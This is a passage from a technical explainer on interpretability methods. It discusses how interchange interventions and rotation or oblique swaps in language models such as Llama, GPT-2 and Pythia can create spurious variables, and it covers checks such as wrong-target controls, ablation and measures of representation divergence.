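At κ = 4, the oblique swap has w = p + 4s, so it can amplify a difference by a factor of 4.1. Capping |r||w| at 2 would exclude this swap.

The proofs also assume that the network gives the algorithm's answer when nothing is swapped. If the base and source are the same input, a swap changes nothing, so it can't fix a case where the network and the algorithm disagree. The assumption is reasonable for addition, which good models get right, but false for the gender rule, since a model writes "is" after "the woman". The theorems can't guarantee perfect IIA in that case, but the construction can still make gender control the verb when the base and source differ.

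### Gender made to control number

Sutter and colleagues tried this in Pythia-1B, a small language model that handles gender and number well. They swapped one coordinate at the last token of the subject, using either a rotation alone or a rotation followed by a 2 × 2 matrix. Together, the rotation and matrix can perform every oblique swap of one coordinate. They trained on 400 pairs of sentences and tested on another 50.

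The score was the average change in log-odds towards the intended verb form, so a score of 1 means the odds rose by a factor of 2.7. Rotations had some effect in Pythia, but the more flexible map worked better and more consistently across layers.

The replication gave mixed results. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best layer scored 2.03 with a rotation and 2.83 with the added matrix, which means the odds rose by factors of about 8 and 17. In GPT-2 Medium, the corresponding scores were 2.53 and 2.46, so the rotation was at least as good.

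In several layers of GPT-2 Medium, the rotation did much better than the more flexible family of maps, for example 2.31 against 1.08 in layer 14. That family includes every rotation, so the gap must come from training and not from the available swaps. Training could also explain part of the difference in Qwen2.

The most important evidence on whether rotations avoid spurious variables comes from GPT-2 Medium. The subject's gender almost certainly doesn't determine a verb's number in this model, yet a rotation made the intended verb form about 12 times more likely relative to the other. Requiring orthogonal directions therefore didn't prevent a spurious variable in a trained language model.

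The flexible map gave a similar result in a sentiment test. Llama 3.1 8B classified sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" as positive or negative. The researchers trained the map so that the noun's topic would decide the answer, with entertainment as positive and food as negative. On words absent from training, swaps between topics multiplied the odds of the intended answer by 37. Swaps within a topic also shifted the odds, by a factor of about 4, so the map didn't isolate the topic cleanly.

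### The carry in Llama

The carry in addition is a more serious case than the gender rule because it is a plausible explanation of what a language model computes. Rotations had done badly at swapping the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, although the model gets over 99% of the sums right. With the added 2 × 2 matrix, Sutter and colleagues could swap it successfully, training on 34,400 pairs and testing on 1,000 others.

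This could have meant that Llama stores the carry along a direction that overlaps with other features, as the theory of superposition would suggest. To check, Sutter and colleagues trained the same kind of map at the same layer with the wrong targets. Copying a carry of 1 into a sum without one should now add n to the answer instead of 10, and copying a carry of 0 into a sum with one should subtract n. For n = 3, copying the carry from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 88, whereas the correct target is 81. For every n, the swap produced these wrong targets with at least 96.6% accuracy.

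There is no reason for Llama to compute a variable that adds 3 when the ones digits carry, so the success with 10 is very weak evidence for a carry variable. But it isn't evidence against one, because even if Llama did use a carry, a map could read it and steer the answer by 3.

Sutter and colleagues got more direct evidence by mapping the plane that the 2 × 2 matrix acts on. They chose points throughout the plane, moved the activation of a random test sum to each point, and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with a carry and sums without one formed two separate groups, but both lay in a region where the answer didn't change. The regions where it rose or fell by 10 lay along the other diagonal. For the subject's grammatical number, a variable that Pythia does use, the natural activations lay inside the regions that produced their own outputs.

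Sutter and colleagues emphasise that the discriminative and steering directions are at right angles in the carry plot, but this angle depends on the plot's coordinates. The region where the natural activations fall is better evidence because it doesn't depend on them. It implies that copying both coordinates of the plane from the source should leave the answer unchanged, even though copying only one changes it by 10. The MLP in GPT-2 behaved similarly, in that copying along one direction had an effect but copying the whole activation had none.

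When the researchers removed the plane from the activation, Llama still got 98.8% of the sums right, compared with 99.1% before. Removing random planes gave an average of 99.12%, with a variation of 0.13 points over ten trials. The learned plane may therefore matter very slightly, but the model doesn't depend on it.

The swap therefore probably worked through a route that Llama doesn't normally use. It is less clear that Llama has no carry variable. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that models can compensate for a missing part, which limits the removal test, and that the model could represent the carry nonlinearly, in which case neither kind of linear map would find it. The carry might also be stored in several places.

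### Swaps that leave the natural distribution

In each of these examples, the swap puts the network into a state that neither the source nor the base produces by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) study such states more generally in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. They call an activation *divergent* if it lies outside the set the network produces on real inputs.

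Divergence is common for simple geometric reasons. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex sets for which such swaps never produce a point outside the set are boxes whose sides line up with the coordinate axes, where every value of one coordinate can occur with every value of the others.

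The variables in an algorithm often aren't independent in this way. If Llama's activation still holds the ones digits 7 and 4, which add to 11, even a perfect swap that changes the carry to 0 creates a combination that no real sum produces. So divergence alone doesn't show that a variable is spurious.

Grant and colleagues also found that three common methods cause divergence in language models: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and swapping with DAS. They measured divergence with the *earth mover's distance*, which is roughly the average distance the points of one set must move to match another set. For all three methods, the distance between the altered and natural activations was greater than the distance between two sets of natural activations.

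Divergence can be harmless, for example when it lies in a null space or affects a variable whose exact size doesn't matter. Suppose the network uses only the sign of variable B, but B's size normally varies with variable A. Swapping B between inputs where it has the same sign creates a new combination of A and B sizes but leaves the output unchanged. Whether such divergence is a problem depends on the claim. A change in the null space of a weight matrix doesn't affect what the matrix computes as a whole, but it can mislead a researcher who is studying individual neurons.

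Harmful divergence activates a part of the network that real inputs leave inactive. One of Grant and colleagues' examples needs no rotation. A network's decision depends on the sign of

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄,

and h₁ = h₂ on all real inputs, so the first two neurons always cancel. The base (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1 and the source (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. Swapping only the second neuron produces (1, 3, 1, 1), with y = −1. The output has changed to the source's, although the second neuron plays no part in the natural decision. (Grant and colleagues think that exact cancellation is unlikely in practice.)

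A test that covers only one context can also miss the harm. In another example, an altered activation gives the expected class in one context. When a context value rises to 0.8, the network outputs a third class that natural activations in that context wouldn't produce.

### Training swaps to stay close to real activations

Their remedy adds a second term to the training loss of DAS. Each swap should produce a certain combination of variable values. The researcher collects real activations that have this combination, averages them to get a target h_t, and penalises the distance from the swapped activation to the target:

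L = ½|h_new − h_t|² − ½ cos(h_new, h_t),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A weight ε sets how much this term counts relative to the usual loss.

Grant and colleagues tested the new term on the experiment in which Alpaca compares an amount with two prices. Small values of ε reduced the divergence without lowering the IIA. They also trained small networks on artificial activations with two meaningful dimensions and 16 dimensions of noise. In this second experiment, they used an oblique map and applied the term only to the swapped coordinates, without the usual loss. The earth mover's distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and the IIA rose from 99.7% to 99.88%.

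Maps trained with the new loss on one group of classes also gave better results when tested on another. Across 30 training runs, the distance in training explained 73% of the variation in IIA on the other group. But the effect was small. On the fitted line, lowering the distance by 0.025 corresponds to an IIA increase of less than one percentage point. The runs also used three different losses, so part of the correlation could come from the choice of loss rather than the divergence itself.

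The average of several real activations may also be unrealistic, as an example from Grant and colleagues shows. The network in that example assigns the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) to class A, each with a positive score. Their average, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), gets a score of 0, so the network doesn't put it in class A, and a swap that reached this target perfectly would fail. For combinations that never occur, such as digits adding to 11 without a carry, there are no real activations to average.

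Grant and colleagues describe the method as a first step. Smaller divergence reduces the risk of activating an unused part of the network but doesn't eliminate it.

### Checks for spurious variables

A *wrong-target control* is easy to add to most swap experiments because only the labels change. The wrong targets should be about as simple as the real one, such as adding 3 instead of 10. Arbitrary labels for each pair would be harder to fit and would make the map look stricter than it is. The important measure is how far the real target's score exceeds the wrong targets' scores. This control would be useful for the counting networks, where linear maps passed the tests for two different algorithms. For example, one could train a swap of Phase to add three response tokens.

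A map of the swap plane shows whether natural activations lie in the regions for their own outputs. For a variable with k > 1 coordinates, the read and write directions can span up to 2k dimensions, which is too many to plot. The researcher can instead copy that whole subspace from the source and check whether the output still follows the swapped variable. This check needs no further training, but it misses a spurious variable if the activation along its steering direction naturally varies with the variable. It also adds nothing for a rotation, whose read and write directions already span the same subspace. For a rotation, copying the component's whole activation is a better comparison, as in GPT-2's MLP.

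*Ablation* removes the subspace to test whether the network depends on it. A small loss of accuracy is hard to interpret on its own, so the researcher should also remove the subspace of a variable that the network is known to use. If that also does little damage, the network is probably compensating, and the test is inconclusive.

Distance from natural activations is useful mainly for choosing which swaps to examine further. A high value of |r||w| is an early warning that researchers can calculate from the map alone. But a parasite feature can steer along a direction that varies on ordinary inputs, so its swaps may produce activations close to natural ones.

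Grant and colleagues propose a further test for swaps that diverge. They fit a flat surface to the nearest real activations of the intended class and take the part of the swapped activation that lies outside that surface. They then add that part to many other real activations. If any output changes by more than a small tolerance, they count the divergence as harmful. The test covers only the contexts that the researcher thinks to include.
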